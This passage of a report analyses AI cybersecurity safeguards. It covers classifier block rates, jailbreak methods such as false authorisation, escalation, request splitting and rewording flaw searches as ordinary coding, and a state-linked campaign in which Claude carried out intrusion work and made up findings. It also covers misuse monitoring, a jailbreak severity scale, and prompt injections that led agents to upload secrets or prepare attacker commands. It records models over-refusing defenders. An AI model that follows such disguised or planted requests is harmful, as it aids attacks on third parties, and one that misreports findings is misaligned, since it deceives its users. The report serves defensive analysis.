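Fable 5.1's looser rule on searching source code also allowed some requests that Fable 5 would have blocked. That helps defenders, but it doesn't show that the classifier got better at telling defenders from attackers.

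Anthropic separately tested how the safeguards on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 treat defensive work. It took cybersecurity sessions from users of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how many each version's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5. This is better evidence than a count of blocks, because both versions were tested on the same sessions and the work was clearly defensive under either version's rules. The result still depends on the language model's judgement of what counts as defensive.

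Fable 5.2 followed in November. Pogorelec reported that blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity, 40% for biology and 55% overall. If nearly all blocks were in those two areas, cybersecurity would have accounted for about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks.

### What a fall in blocks shows

A 60% fall in blocks probably means that defenders get fewer interruptions. In the example of a million requests, the classifier blocked 10,098, only 99 of which were harmful. A 60% fall would remove about 6,059 blocks, and at most 99 of those could be harmful requests that the classifier no longer detects.

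For the same reason, the number of blocks is a very poor measure of security. A classifier that missed every harmful request would still produce 99% as many blocks as before. The fall in blocks therefore neither supports nor undermines Anthropic's assurance that Fable 5.2's safeguards are just as robust.

The example simplifies what Anthropic is trying to block. Its policy for Fable also covers penetration testing and exploit development, whoever asks for them, and such requests must be far more common than real attacks. Some of the fall could therefore come from the classifier missing prohibited requests. Many of these would come from legitimate professionals, who would benefit from the error.

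The people using Fable may also have changed. Anthropic expanded its verification programme in October, which lets more security organisations use Mythos instead. Other users who were repeatedly blocked may have moved to another company's model. Either change would reduce the number of blocks even if the classifier had stayed the same. Running both versions of the classifier on the same traffic would rule this out.

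Developers have to test detection separately, using requests they already know are harmful. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially all the examples in Anthropic's main test of this kind. For a separate test of vulnerability searches, the company drew its examples from traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out. This excluded any harmful searches the probes missed, so the test may have left out the requests that are hardest to detect.

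## How jailbreaks get past security guardrails

A jailbreak disguises a harmful request as something the guardrails allow, or puts it in a form they do not detect. Harmful requests are unusually easy to disguise in cybersecurity. Someone who asks how to make a nerve agent has few plausible excuses, but a criminal who wants help breaking into a network can claim to be a penetration tester, as many other users who ask for such help are. The steps of an intrusion are also ordinary technical work, so an attacker can ask for help with them without mentioning a crime.

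### Why safety training leaves gaps

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes the standard explanation, which gives two reasons why a model trained to refuse harmful requests might still answer them.

Jailbreaks can exploit two weaknesses in safety training. The first is called competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to avoid harm, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. The second is called mismatched generalisation. A model learns its abilities from far more varied text than its safety training covers, so it may understand a request in an unusual format without having learned to refuse it.

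Wei and colleagues designed attacks around each idea and tried them on models such as GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on all 32 requests drawn from the developers' red teaming, though any on-topic reply counted as a success, even if it was inaccurate. A control experiment is better evidence for the theory. One attack gave GPT-4 instructions that made a refusal hard to write, and when the researchers reversed those instructions, the attack failed on every request.

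The models that Wei and colleagues tested are long obsolete, but their advice still applies. They argued that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, because otherwise an attacker can exploit an ability that the model has but the safeguard lacks. A probe that reads the model's activations partly meets this requirement, since it works from the model's own representation of the text.

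Later work has mostly refined the theory. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts the gaps by the domains of language that a model's training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that jailbreak techniques a model resists individually can work when combined, because the combination is less like anything in its safety training. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, so it aims to make them hard to find.

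### False authorisation and fictional settings

An attacker who claims to have permission, or who presents an attack as a class exercise or a scene in a novel, exploits competing objectives by giving the model a reason to help.

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a stated purpose affects whether models refuse. Five models received the same 50 security tasks with and without one of four purposes: a lab assignment, work for a company's security team, a penetration test for a client, or a benchmark. The purpose made little difference to three of the models, but GPT-5.6 Terra refused 54.5% of the risky requests without a stated purpose and 20.8% to 50.6% with one.

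Opus 5.5 refused every risky request in all conditions. The stories only reduced its compliance with safe requests, from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%. A defender who honestly explained the job was therefore more likely to be refused.

These results probably reflect the companies' filters more than the models' own judgement. In the main test by Saebo and colleagues, which covered seven models without downloadable weights, outside filters and fallbacks accounted for 99.5% of refusals.

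The best defence is to give an unverified claim little weight. A developer can judge the technical work instead, as Linder and colleagues propose, or check the user's identity separately. The same reasoning applies to fiction, since a working exploit written for a novel can also be used in a real attack.

### Disguised wording and automated search

Some jailbreaks disguise a request, for example by encoding it in an unusual way or replacing incriminating words with innocent ones. They exploit mismatched generalisation, in which a model can understand formats that its safety training did not cover. Developers can train on more formats, but they cannot anticipate them all. Checking the reply together with the request, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, helps more because the attacker eventually needs a usable answer.

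A program can search for jailbreaks automatically by trying many versions of a request, checking which ones pass, and building on the successes. The attacker does not need to know why a phrasing works. The search exploits the irregular boundary between what a model answers and what it refuses, and the information gained from every refusal or block.

A search also leaves many similar failures on one account, so the monitoring that catches other repeated attempts works against it too.

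### Gradual escalation

In a gradual escalation, the attacker starts with a harmless question and asks for slightly more each time. The model's earlier answers make it more likely to comply with the next request.

To measure the effect of precedent, Yang and colleagues asked eight models the same 50 ambiguous security questions after an invented conversation history in which the assistant had either accepted or refused an earlier request. The models gave full answers 81.0% of the time after an acceptance, 75.3% with no history and 57.8% after a refusal. In a smaller test, even an acceptance on an unrelated subject led to more full answers than a refusal did (108 out of 160, against 67).

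An ordinary chat user cannot write the model's side of the conversation, so a real attacker would have to get the model to accept each request. The larger effect also hurts defenders, who may get less help for the rest of a conversation after one mistaken refusal.

Leading up to a request with preliminary questions can also make a model more likely to refuse. In another test, the researchers preceded each request with questions about how the technique worked, whether it was feasible and how to demonstrate it in a limited way. Full answers fell from 445 out of 600 to 343. Among the responses that changed from a full answer to a refusal, 54% referred to the earlier conversation, compared with 5% of those that remained full answers. However, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra became more likely to help.

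Some of that caution was misplaced, since full answers to benign questions also fell, from 199 to 180 out of 200. Still, the results support the usual defence against escalation, which is to judge the whole conversation instead of the latest message.

### Request splitting

A model may refuse a request when it sees all the steps together, so an attacker has reason to split it. In request splitting, the attacker sends each part in a separate conversation, or even from a separate account, and combines the answers elsewhere. The 2023 theory does not really cover this technique, because safety training has not failed when a model answers a single part that it had no reason to refuse.

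Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, studied an attacker with two models. One is capable but guarded, and the other is weak but will do anything. The weak model divides up the task, sends the harmless-looking parts to the strong one and assembles the answers. The researchers define the attacker's gain, or misuse uplift, as

Δ = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak),

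where *r* is the share of harmful tasks completed, first with the strong model's help and then by the weak model alone. A jailbreak that produces only what the weak model already knew has an uplift of zero.

One study compared several attacks on 50 difficult biosecurity questions. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly, 13.0% under gradual escalation and at most 18.7% under automated search. Splitting the questions into parts raised this to between 45.3% and 50.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much less strict, and splitting did slightly worse than the other methods against it. This suggests that splitting helps most against the best-guarded models.

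The questions were multiple-choice, so some right answers were guesses. The parts of a network attack must also work together, and a weak model may be unable to manage that. In the Trajectory Labs test, most attempts that split up the task failed to produce a working exploit.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-documented real case combined task splitting with a false identity. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

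The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. They also built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that divided each intrusion into small technical jobs and assigned them to separate agents. One agent might scan for weaknesses while another checked whether a password worked. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the software kept track of how the jobs fitted together.

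Claude mapped networks, found and exploited flaws, collected passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scanning to exploitation. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source penetration-testing programs.

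Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything. The 80% to 90% figure is a share of the effort and is therefore weak evidence of how much of that effort was useful.

The attackers' cover story only partly explains Claude's cooperation. Anthropic emphasises that the separate agents lacked the wider context, but it also describes Claude tracking operations over several days and sorting a victim's data by its intelligence value, which a defensive test rarely requires. At least some of the agents probably had enough information to be suspicious.

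The group's sustained activity eventually exposed the campaign. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could type. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. It then improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began working on ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

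Some outside experts were sceptical. Martin Zugec of the security company Bitdefender told the BBC that Anthropic had made bold claims without verifiable evidence. The report listed none of the internet addresses or files that investigators normally publish to help other companies search for the same intruders. Dan Tentler of Phobos Group, another security company, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could get them to do.

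Zugec's objection is hard to answer from the published report. Tentler's is weaker because the attackers did not need special abilities. Models answered most of the security requests in the student competition study, and GTG-1002 could rephrase or resend any request that failed.

### Misuse cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes technical details that others can check, and Microsoft had separately described one group's methods in July.

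| Case | Suspected operators | Reported targets | Use of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian state-linked spies | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Rebuilding malware whenever security software detected it |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Searching for unknown flaws in security products around the clock |
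| GTG-50014 | Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group | Many companies, including one provider with about 200 affected customers | Exploring victims' systems and extracting data |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies in four days | Running parallel scans and break-in attempts |
| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | 42 organisations, at least 14 of them breached | Developing an exploit and building a site that exposed people's personal data |

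*Selected hacking cases, from Anthropic.*

Anthropic concludes that GTG-1002's way of operating has spread to criminals and lone activists, partly because anyone can now download similar software. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results.

Several of these attackers also stole API keys, the codes that let a company's software use a model, so that their requests appeared to come from real customers. The activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, mixing its traffic with the owners'. GTG-50020 obtained keys through prompt injection rather than a jailbreak, by planting instructions for an AI company's automated system to read.

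Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos. The attackers in its report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus instead. Stronger safeguards may have kept them away from Fable, but the attackers may also have found the other models good enough. The report also would not include a successful attacker whom Anthropic failed to notice.

The same problem affects a larger study, in which Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, 67.3% of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic found that the most dangerous users now stood out for how they organised AI agents rather than for their technical skill. It has since adjusted its classifiers and probes to look for this behaviour.

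### What monitoring across requests adds

A pattern like that appears only over many requests. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers send a certain kind of request three times as often as other users. One such request raises the chance that its sender is an attacker from 0.01% to 0.03%, far too low to justify a block. Ten such requests multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, and raise the chance to about 86%.

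This assumes that each request is independent evidence, but requests from penetration testers are not, since a tester might send all ten in an afternoon. If there are ten testers for every attacker and they send the same requests, the chance that a sender is an attacker cannot rise above one in eleven, however many requests they send. Monitoring can identify accounts that are carrying out attacks, but it needs other information, such as verified permission, to tell which attacks are authorised.

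Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 simulated agent sessions. The monitors they designed to judge the agent's actions distinguished split-up attacks from harmless sessions well, with an AUC of 0.95, but were much worse at recognising when the harm began.

A monitor must warn before an attack is complete, because stolen data can't be taken back. In one simulated session, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen passwords to the attacker at message 68. A warning at message 1 would have had no basis, and one at message 71 would have come too late. Pramod and colleagues therefore credit a monitor only if its first warning falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. All the monitors scored poorly on this measure for split-up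 attacks.

Blocks can also come too late. Saebo and colleagues found 12 tasks in which Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra left a working demonstration or exploit in its files before the task was refused or blocked. Newer systems may stop sooner, since GPT-6 Astra stopped immediately in 863 of 865 cases.

### Attackers with many accounts

Monitoring is much weaker if the provider cannot tell which requests belong together. In the earlier calculation, an attacker who sent the ten requests from ten unconnected accounts would leave each account at 0.03%.

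An attacker can split an attack into parts and request each part from a different account. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that better analysis of the requests cannot solve this problem. Three accounts that each ask for one part may belong to three strangers with innocent projects or to one attacker who will combine the answers. If the provider sees exactly the same thing in both cases, any rule it follows must treat them alike.

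A provider could still block some of the parts. The researchers built 91 harmful tasks that needed about four parts each, and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. If a provider blocked 1% of requests for these parts at random, a four-part attack would get through 0.99⁴, or 96%, of the time. Halving the attacker's chances would mean also blocking about 16% of the harmless requests, and the attacker could try again from another account.

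Sun and colleagues tested ten defences, and none stopped the attacks without blocking more than 1% of the matching harmless requests or more than 0.5% of unrelated ones. An attacker who learned from which requests got through succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who followed a fixed plan. Attackers counted as successful if they received every part, which is easier than carrying out an attack. Real attackers also make mistakes that link their accounts to one another. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of a server and several of the access codes used to run the operation.

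Sun and colleagues recommend measures that make requests easier to connect or identities harder to replace, such as reliable identity checks and a cost for opening new accounts. Both take some privacy or convenience away from honest users. Neither would necessarily have stopped the activist with the stolen keys, whose requests came from real customers' established accounts. A provider would have had to notice that activity on those accounts had changed, and then work out which requests came from the customers themselves.

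## The Claude Fable 5 dispute and the severity of a jailbreak

In June 2026, Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for 19 days because of a dispute over a single jailbreak. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, while the US government treated it as a threat to national security. They had no agreed way to measure how serious it was. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with several other companies.

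### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone on Tuesday 9 June. On the same day, it released Mythos 5, the same model with fewer guardrails, to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work.

*100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) describes how researchers at Amazon got past Fable's guardrails. Fable refused a request to look for security flaws, so the researchers reworded it as ordinary programming work. Fable then identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating an exploit for one of them.

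The government learned of Amazon's report and applied export controls to both models on Friday 12 June. The order barred foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. Stokel-Walker reported that the ban included Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. Its other models stayed available.

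On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an additional classifier.

### What the jailbreak was worth to an attacker

Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models and reported that many of them, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration exploit, even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. An attacker would therefore have gained nothing from these particular answers.

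This is good evidence about the answers in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about the method. According to Stan, the researchers used open-source code with known or deliberately planted flaws, which other models might also be expected to find. A more informative test would use the same wording on code with flaws that only Fable could find. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. It also says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined the guardrails used before and after the dispute and agreed that both were extremely strong.

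Anthropic describes what Amazon obtained as routine defensive work that Fable blocked only as part of its safety margin. This description fits the list of vulnerabilities better than the exploit, because Anthropic's own policy classes exploit development as high-risk. Fable therefore did something its classifiers were supposed to stop, even though the result was of no special use to an attacker.

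### The government's reasons and the objections

The government cited national security for the order, and its worry was reasonable. Anthropic itself said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit flaws better than any other model. Fable 5 was the same model with more guardrails, and within three days of its release the government had a report that someone had bypassed them. The government could not be sure how much more the method would unlock.

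Export controls were an odd response, because a jailbreak works equally well for users of any nationality. Peter Swire, a professor at Georgia Tech who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Stokel-Walker that the government's real aim was to stop everyone, including Americans, from using the models. He compared the order to US rules in the early 1990s that treated encryption products as munitions and tightly restricted their export. The Clinton administration loosened many of those rules later in the decade.

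On 15 June, about 100 security experts published an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision. They included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook and Yahoo, and Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. They argued that the order took the best models away from defenders, created market uncertainty and endangered America's lead in AI "without any real risk to justify it" (quoted in Stan).

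The signatories' point about defenders is most convincing for Mythos 5. Only vetted organisations had it, and Anthropic had deliberately given it fewer guardrails, so a way past Fable's guardrails was little evidence of the risk from Mythos. The claim that there was no real risk depended on the jailbreak being as limited as it looked, which was harder to know three days after the order. Several signatories also run security companies, which gives them expertise but also a commercial interest in access to strong models.

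Anthropic warned more broadly in its 12 June statement that new models would essentially stop coming out if the government applied the same standard to the whole industry, according to a summary in *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). This is right if the standard is that nobody can find any jailbreak, since no developer is likely to meet it. But the government could have had in mind a narrower standard that applied only to models with exceptional hacking abilities, and few models would have failed that standard in June.

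### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained the additional classifier to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report and says the classifier blocks that specific method in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, Fable may give some information but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The figure applies to one known method, so it does not measure how well the classifier would detect the same request disguised in a new way.

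As a tradeoff, the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. This was hard to avoid because the jailbreak disguised a search for flaws as ordinary programming. A classifier that catches such disguised requests will also catch some genuine programming requests that are benign under Anthropic's own policy.

Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had matched Fable on Amazon's examples. For flaws that easy to find, the new classifier may do little more than change which model finds them. It would mainly help against someone who used the same method to look for flaws that Opus would miss. Anthropic hasn't said how often that is likely to happen, or how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks, so it is hard to tell whether the added protection justifies the extra blocking.

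In October, after the dispute had ended, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said that the company's generally available models still blocked most cybersecurity work and that Anthropic was trying to reduce false positives for secure coding.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three types according to what they unlock:

- A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers, but only for material in the safety margin or, sometimes, for ambiguous requests such as a search for vulnerabilities.
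- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour. Anthropic usually considers its severity low to moderate, because the attacker can do only one thing with it.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

By 30 June, Anthropic had judged all the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 to be minor and knew of no universal ones. However, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic and its partners were still working on a standard definition of a universal jailbreak.

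Whether something counts as a minor jailbreak also depends on how cautious the developer is. Getting a list of simple flaws from a model is a jailbreak if the developer blocks such searches as a precaution, but not if it allows everyone to run them. A wide safety margin therefore leads to more reports of jailbreaks, and a government that reacted to the number of reports would penalise the more careful developer.

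The three types are also of little use for judging how severe a particular narrow jailbreak is. A narrow jailbreak that reveals a single unknown flaw in software used by every bank could do more damage than a universal jailbreak of a weak model.

### The draft severity scale

Security teams share a standard for rating software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need a similar standard, because nobody will ever eliminate them and organisations have to decide which to deal with first.

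At the start of July, Anthropic published a draft of such a system, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below it. A finding's level depends on its scores on four axes.

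| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
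| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

*The axes of the draft CJS scale, from Anthropic.*

Two of the axes involve different kinds of expertise. Capability gain depends on knowledge of hacking, so a jailbreak scores higher if it helps experts as well as novices, and lower if many of the model's answers are wrong and the attacker needs an expert to pick out the good ones. Ease of weaponisation depends on skill with language models, so a jailbreak could help an expert hacker a great deal and still be very hard to use.

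Anthropic adds up the four scores to get an initial level. Addition suits a scale on which every step multiplies the severity. The risk from a jailbreak is roughly a product of how much it helps with one attack (*G*), how many attacks it works for (*B*), how easily attackers can use it (*E*) and how easily they can get hold of it (*D*). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(*G* × *B* × *E* × *D*) = log *G* + log *B* + log *E* + log *D*

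This works if an extra point on any axis multiplies the risk by about the same factor. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit", and it is a guess that a point for discoverability matters as much as a point for capability gain.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. This also fits the product, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new adds no risk, even if many people use it. Based on Anthropic's account of the weaker models, Amazon's method would probably get CJS-0, even though it needed very little skill.

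The initial level is a floor. Graders can raise it if they think the scores understate the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The jailbreak produced something dangerous enough to need a response by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.
- The developer has no way to fix the weakness soon.
- The jailbreak works together with other unfixed ones to create a much larger risk.

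Anthropic says it will start deploying temporary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity. Its example is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. A government would still have to decide which level of severity justified withdrawing a model from all users.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and now

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, the logging flaw from December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large.

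If the technique worked only for that one flaw, it would have scored zero for breadth, which would have lowered the total, perhaps to a level that looked far too mild. The graders could then have raised it, because a new critical flaw in widely used software is one of Anthropic's reasons for raising a total.

Scanners already detect the flaw, so the same jailbreak would bring no capability gain today and its scoring would stop at CJS-0. The floor doesn't prevent this drop, because each assessment compares the jailbreak with the tools available at the time.

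### The moving baseline

A rating that changes with the available tools is reasonable, but it goes out of date. A technique that gets Fable 5 to find only simple flaws might get its successor to find new and serious ones. Developers would therefore need to retest even their CJS-0 jailbreaks on every stronger model, and a published rating should include the model and the date.

It is also unclear how to count other developers' jailbroken models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a non-profit that evaluates AI safety, tested how much it would cost an attacker to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300.

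An attacker with $300 can therefore get some help from a jailbroken rival model. If that model counts as an existing tool, a jailbreak of Fable adds less to what the attacker could already do, and the jailbreak's severity rating falls because other developers' guardrails are weak. If it doesn't count, the scale will overstate what some attackers gain from jailbreaking Fable. The best approach is probably to count it and compare what the models can do once jailbroken, since Fable may still be much better at the hardest tasks.

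The breadth axis also leaves out how many models a technique works on, and counts only the tasks. A technique that works on several companies' models is harder to deal with because each company has to fix it. *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a separate scoring system, from the security group 0DIN, that treats a jailbreak's reach across models as a basic part of the score.

### Narrow jailbreaks that combine

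Several narrow jailbreaks can be serious in combination. Suppose an attack has four steps: finding a flaw, exploiting it, gaining administrator privileges and copying the data out. Four jailbreaks might each unlock one step and get a low rating, but an attacker with all four could carry out the whole attack.

Anthropic's draft allows for this by letting graders raise the level of jailbreaks that work together, but someone has to notice the connection first. Ten unfixed jailbreaks can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and most of these combinations will be harmless. Graders would probably have to work backwards from known kinds of attack and check whether the unfixed jailbreaks together cover every step.

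No single developer can do this fully, because an attacker could use one company's model to find a flaw and another's to exploit it, and each company would see only a narrow failure. Request splitting is even harder to rate, because there might be no individual jailbreak to assess. The method is broad, but it gave the testers at Trajectory Labs little added capability.

### Who decides the rating

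Anthropic wrote the first draft of the scale just after a dispute about its own product, and the draft would probably give the jailbreak in that dispute the lowest possible rating. That rating could still be right, and anyone with Amazon's prompts and code could check whether the weaker models, which are widely available, produce the same results.

Other scores leave more room for self-interest. The floor stops a developer from lowering the total afterward, but the developer still chooses the scores that go into it. A developer who wanted a low rating could decide that a technique needs a lot of skill or that few attackers would find it. A technique also scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it secret, so a developer could lower the rating by getting reporters to sign confidentiality agreements. Secrecy reduces the risk for a while, but it doesn't stop someone else from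 discovering the technique.

The main outside criticism comes from Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI. They support the CJS scale but object to developers grading jailbreaks of their own models, often by unpublished rules. Developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to play down successful jailbreaks.

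A jailbreak can also go unrated if the developer never properly receives the report. Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI in October 2025, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Google helped draft the CJS scale, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind's vulnerability programme excludes jailbreaks. Google says such a programme is unsuitable for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several fields.

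Anthropic is much more open about jailbreaks related to cybersecurity than about those related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anyone can report a cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish the findings after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the Fable dispute, which is plausible because Anthropic opened the cybersecurity programme when the model returned.

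They want every developer to publish rules detailed enough for an outside expert to apply, and to let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer could overrule that expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published totals. Those totals would expose any habit of rating jailbreaks too low.

In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, rate them and notify all affected developers and government bodies at the same time. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities took a step toward this with FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT.

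A clearinghouse would remove the developer's control over the rating. It could also spot combinations of jailbreaks that work across different companies' models. But attackers would want to steal its collection of working jailbreaks, so it would need excellent security. FAR.AI already tests models for developers and might gain work from such a system, though this doesn't weaken the argument against self-grading.

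The industry has so far moved towards common rules rather than independent graders. Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own rating system modelled on CVSS. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of the four CJS axes.

The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, according to announcements listed in Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. Common rules could make it harder for two of these companies to give the same jailbreak very different ratings. They would do less to counter the companies' shared interest in low ratings, unless somebody outside the industry could check the scores.

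## Prompt injection against security agents

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that a model reads. Security agents are obvious targets because they examine things that attackers have written. The severity scales for jailbreaks, by contrast, grade what a user can get out of a model.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request, and any web page or file the agent has opened as one sequence of tokens. Labels mark where each part came from, but the model processes all the parts in the same way, and nothing in its design forces it to follow instructions in one part and only analyse another.

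Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, trace the problem to attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QKᵀ*/√*d*)*V*

*Q* describes what information is relevant to each token, *K* describes what each token can be matched on, and *V* is the information the token contributes. Multiplying *Q* by *K* gives a score for each pair of tokens. Dividing by √*d*, where *d* is the length of each list of numbers in *K*, keeps the scores from getting too large, and softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1. Tokens with higher scores have more influence, but the attention formula has no term for whether a token came from the user or from a hostile server.

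Prompt injection may still be solvable. The labels that tell a model where text came from are tokens too, so training can teach it to ignore orders that arrive in a web page. Newer models do this much better than older ones, but the behavior is learned, and unusual text can defeat it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, a similar weakness in databases, by sending the command and the data separately, but language models have no separate channel for data.

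*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent with command-line access obeyed a planted order despite an explicit warning about malicious injections. The order, on a page the agent read, was to upload secret files. The agent first noted that uploading secrets was not allowed. But the page also contained a paragraph that imitated the agent's own reasoning and justified the upload, and the agent then went ahead with it.

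### How one injection works

Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI, an open-source framework for building security agents. In one demonstration, the user told a CAI agent to test a web server that an attacker controlled. The agent requested basic information about the server and got an ordinary reply, so it downloaded the page.

The page contained a planted note that looked like a system message and presented a disguised command as evidence of a security flaw. The agent reported a vulnerability, decoded the command and prepared to run it. The command would have connected the tester's computer to the attacker's and handed over control. The researchers stopped the demonstration before the agent ran the command, less than 20 seconds after the demonstration began.

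The agent already had its operator's permission to run commands, so the planted command would have run with the same permission and the attacker did not have to break into anything. The command could have read any file the agent could read and used any password stored in those files. In another version of the attack, the agent sent its settings, including its key to a paid service, to the attacker's server.

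CAI had wrapped the page in markers labeling its contents as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning believe the markers made the planted text seem more trustworthy. They don't report a comparison without the markers, so the markers may instead have had no effect.

### Why security agents are unusually exposed

T Y and Nath (2026), in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, survey 20 frameworks for agents that carry out penetration tests. They describe three boundaries that an attacker might cross:

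- The model boundary lies between the language model and the agent software built on it. Somebody who poisons the model's training data crosses this one.
- The context boundary separates trusted instructions from outside material, such as web pages, retrieved documents and the agent's saved notes.
- The execution boundary separates the text a model writes from the commands that software then runs.

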